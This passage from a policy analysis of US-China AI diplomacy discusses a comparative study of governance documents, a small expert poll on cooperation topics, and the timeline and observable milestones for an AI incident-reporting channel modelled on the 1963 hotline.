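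The two countries' documents overlapped at least moderately on every major category of risk except privacy. They overlapped strongly on transparency towards users, meaning how much people can find out about an AI system and its outputs. Both countries' documents also showed concern about unreliable systems and support for involving companies and other outsiders in governance.

The study is a useful list of subjects that should be familiar to both sides, but it is weak evidence of what they would agree to do. It used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the researchers did not calculate how consistently different people applied the labels. Much of the American material came from a Biden executive order that Trump rescinded after the researchers had finished. The documents also concern domestic rules, and a government that wants companies to be open with their customers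 may still refuse to tell a rival government about a failed test.

Kimmel took some of the twelve topics in his 2026 poll from this study. His 13 respondents scored each topic from 1 to 5 in two ways. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks would make meaningful progress, given the many ways in which US-China dialogues fail. Value meant how much the topic mattered for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. Four topics did best on the two scores combined:

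- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from terrorists and other non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The seven former officials agreed with the six Track II and safety experts that cooperation on the topics was valuable, but considered the topics less urgent. The sample was tiny and hand-picked. If one former official changed a score from 2 to 5, that group's average would rise by 0.43, which could easily change how the topics rank. The poll is more useful as advice from people who have sat through difficult talks than as a measure of expert opinion.

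None of the four leading topics is a procedure for reporting incidents. Progress on biological weapons would reduce a real danger and help the officials involved get to know one another. But an official in Beijing would still need to know whom to call about a runaway agent. The two governments could assign the channel to technical staff and start the dialogue with Kimmel's topics.

Sam Bresnick of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has a simpler aim for the first meetings. He told VOA that "the low-hanging fruit is this risk conversation", in which each country explains how it sees the dangers and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation.

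### How fast diplomacy and AI are moving

A little over 34 months passed between the Woodside meeting and the agreement to create an incident channel. If the next step took as long, it would come in the summer of 2029.

That might be too late, depending on when AGI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, superintelligence would come in 2030 without a slowdown, and Kimmel notes that under the plan the two countries would agree to pause AI training by 2029. If Kreps was right in 2025 to assume that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, diplomats could take another 34 months and still have more than a decade left before AGI.

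But 34 months is probably a poor guide to the next step, because neither government was working on a channel for much of that time. Once Trump and Xi had agreed to talk, their governments took only four months to announce one. The comparison is also too optimistic in one respect, because it treats an announced channel as a working one.

The Moscow-Washington hotline opened 71 days after the two governments signed their agreement in June 1963. On the same schedule, the AI channel would open on 5 December 2026, but its negotiators had more left to do. American and Soviet negotiators had settled the route and equipment before signing, which took them from December to June, whereas in September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed only that a channel should exist.

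At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the computation needed for a given level of AI ability fell to about a twenty-third of its earlier level in the 34 months between Biden and Xi's meeting at Woodside and September 2026. If they are right, organisations that could not have built a certain kind of model at the start of that period could afford to by the end. A channel designed around a handful of large American and Chinese laboratories could soon leave out many of the places where an incident might start.

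The channel needs to open before the next serious incident, which could come long before AGI. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2 per cent chance each month of an AI accident that one of the two governments might mistake for an attack. The chance that such an accident happens before the channel opens is about 11 per cent if opening it takes six months, and about 50 per cent if it takes 34 months. So even people who expect AGI in 2050 have reason to want the simplest version of the channel soon.

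### Signs that the channel could be used

The two governments need not publish the names of their duty officers, and they will want to keep some procedures secret. Outsiders could still look for signs that the channel was becoming usable:

- Each government says which office answers and confirms that it has staff at all hours.
- The two sides exchange test messages and report how long the replies took.
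- They agree on a short message form in Chinese and English, and on a provisional list of events to report.
- Each country requires its leading AI companies to report serious incidents to the government within a fixed number of hours or days.
- They agree on how the receiving government may use the information.
- Officials who would handle a real incident, including some from companies, rehearse one together.
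- One government sends a real warning about a small incident, and the other replies with something useful.

The governments could probably arrange the office, the test messages and the form within months, because none of these requires a new law or an agreement about chips or Taiwan. Company reporting would take longer if it required legislation. These steps would let each government ask the other about an alarming event, but neither would learn from them when the other was about to reach AGI.

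Another dispute may soon threaten the AI talks. They began as part of the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs or chips could end them too. China threatened countermeasures against the American chip restrictions of 16 November, according to NDTV, and the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, where they could tell officials to keep the channel running whatever happens to the truce. If Chinese and American staff kept answering each other's test messages during a trade dispute, both governments would have more reason to expect an answer in an emergency.
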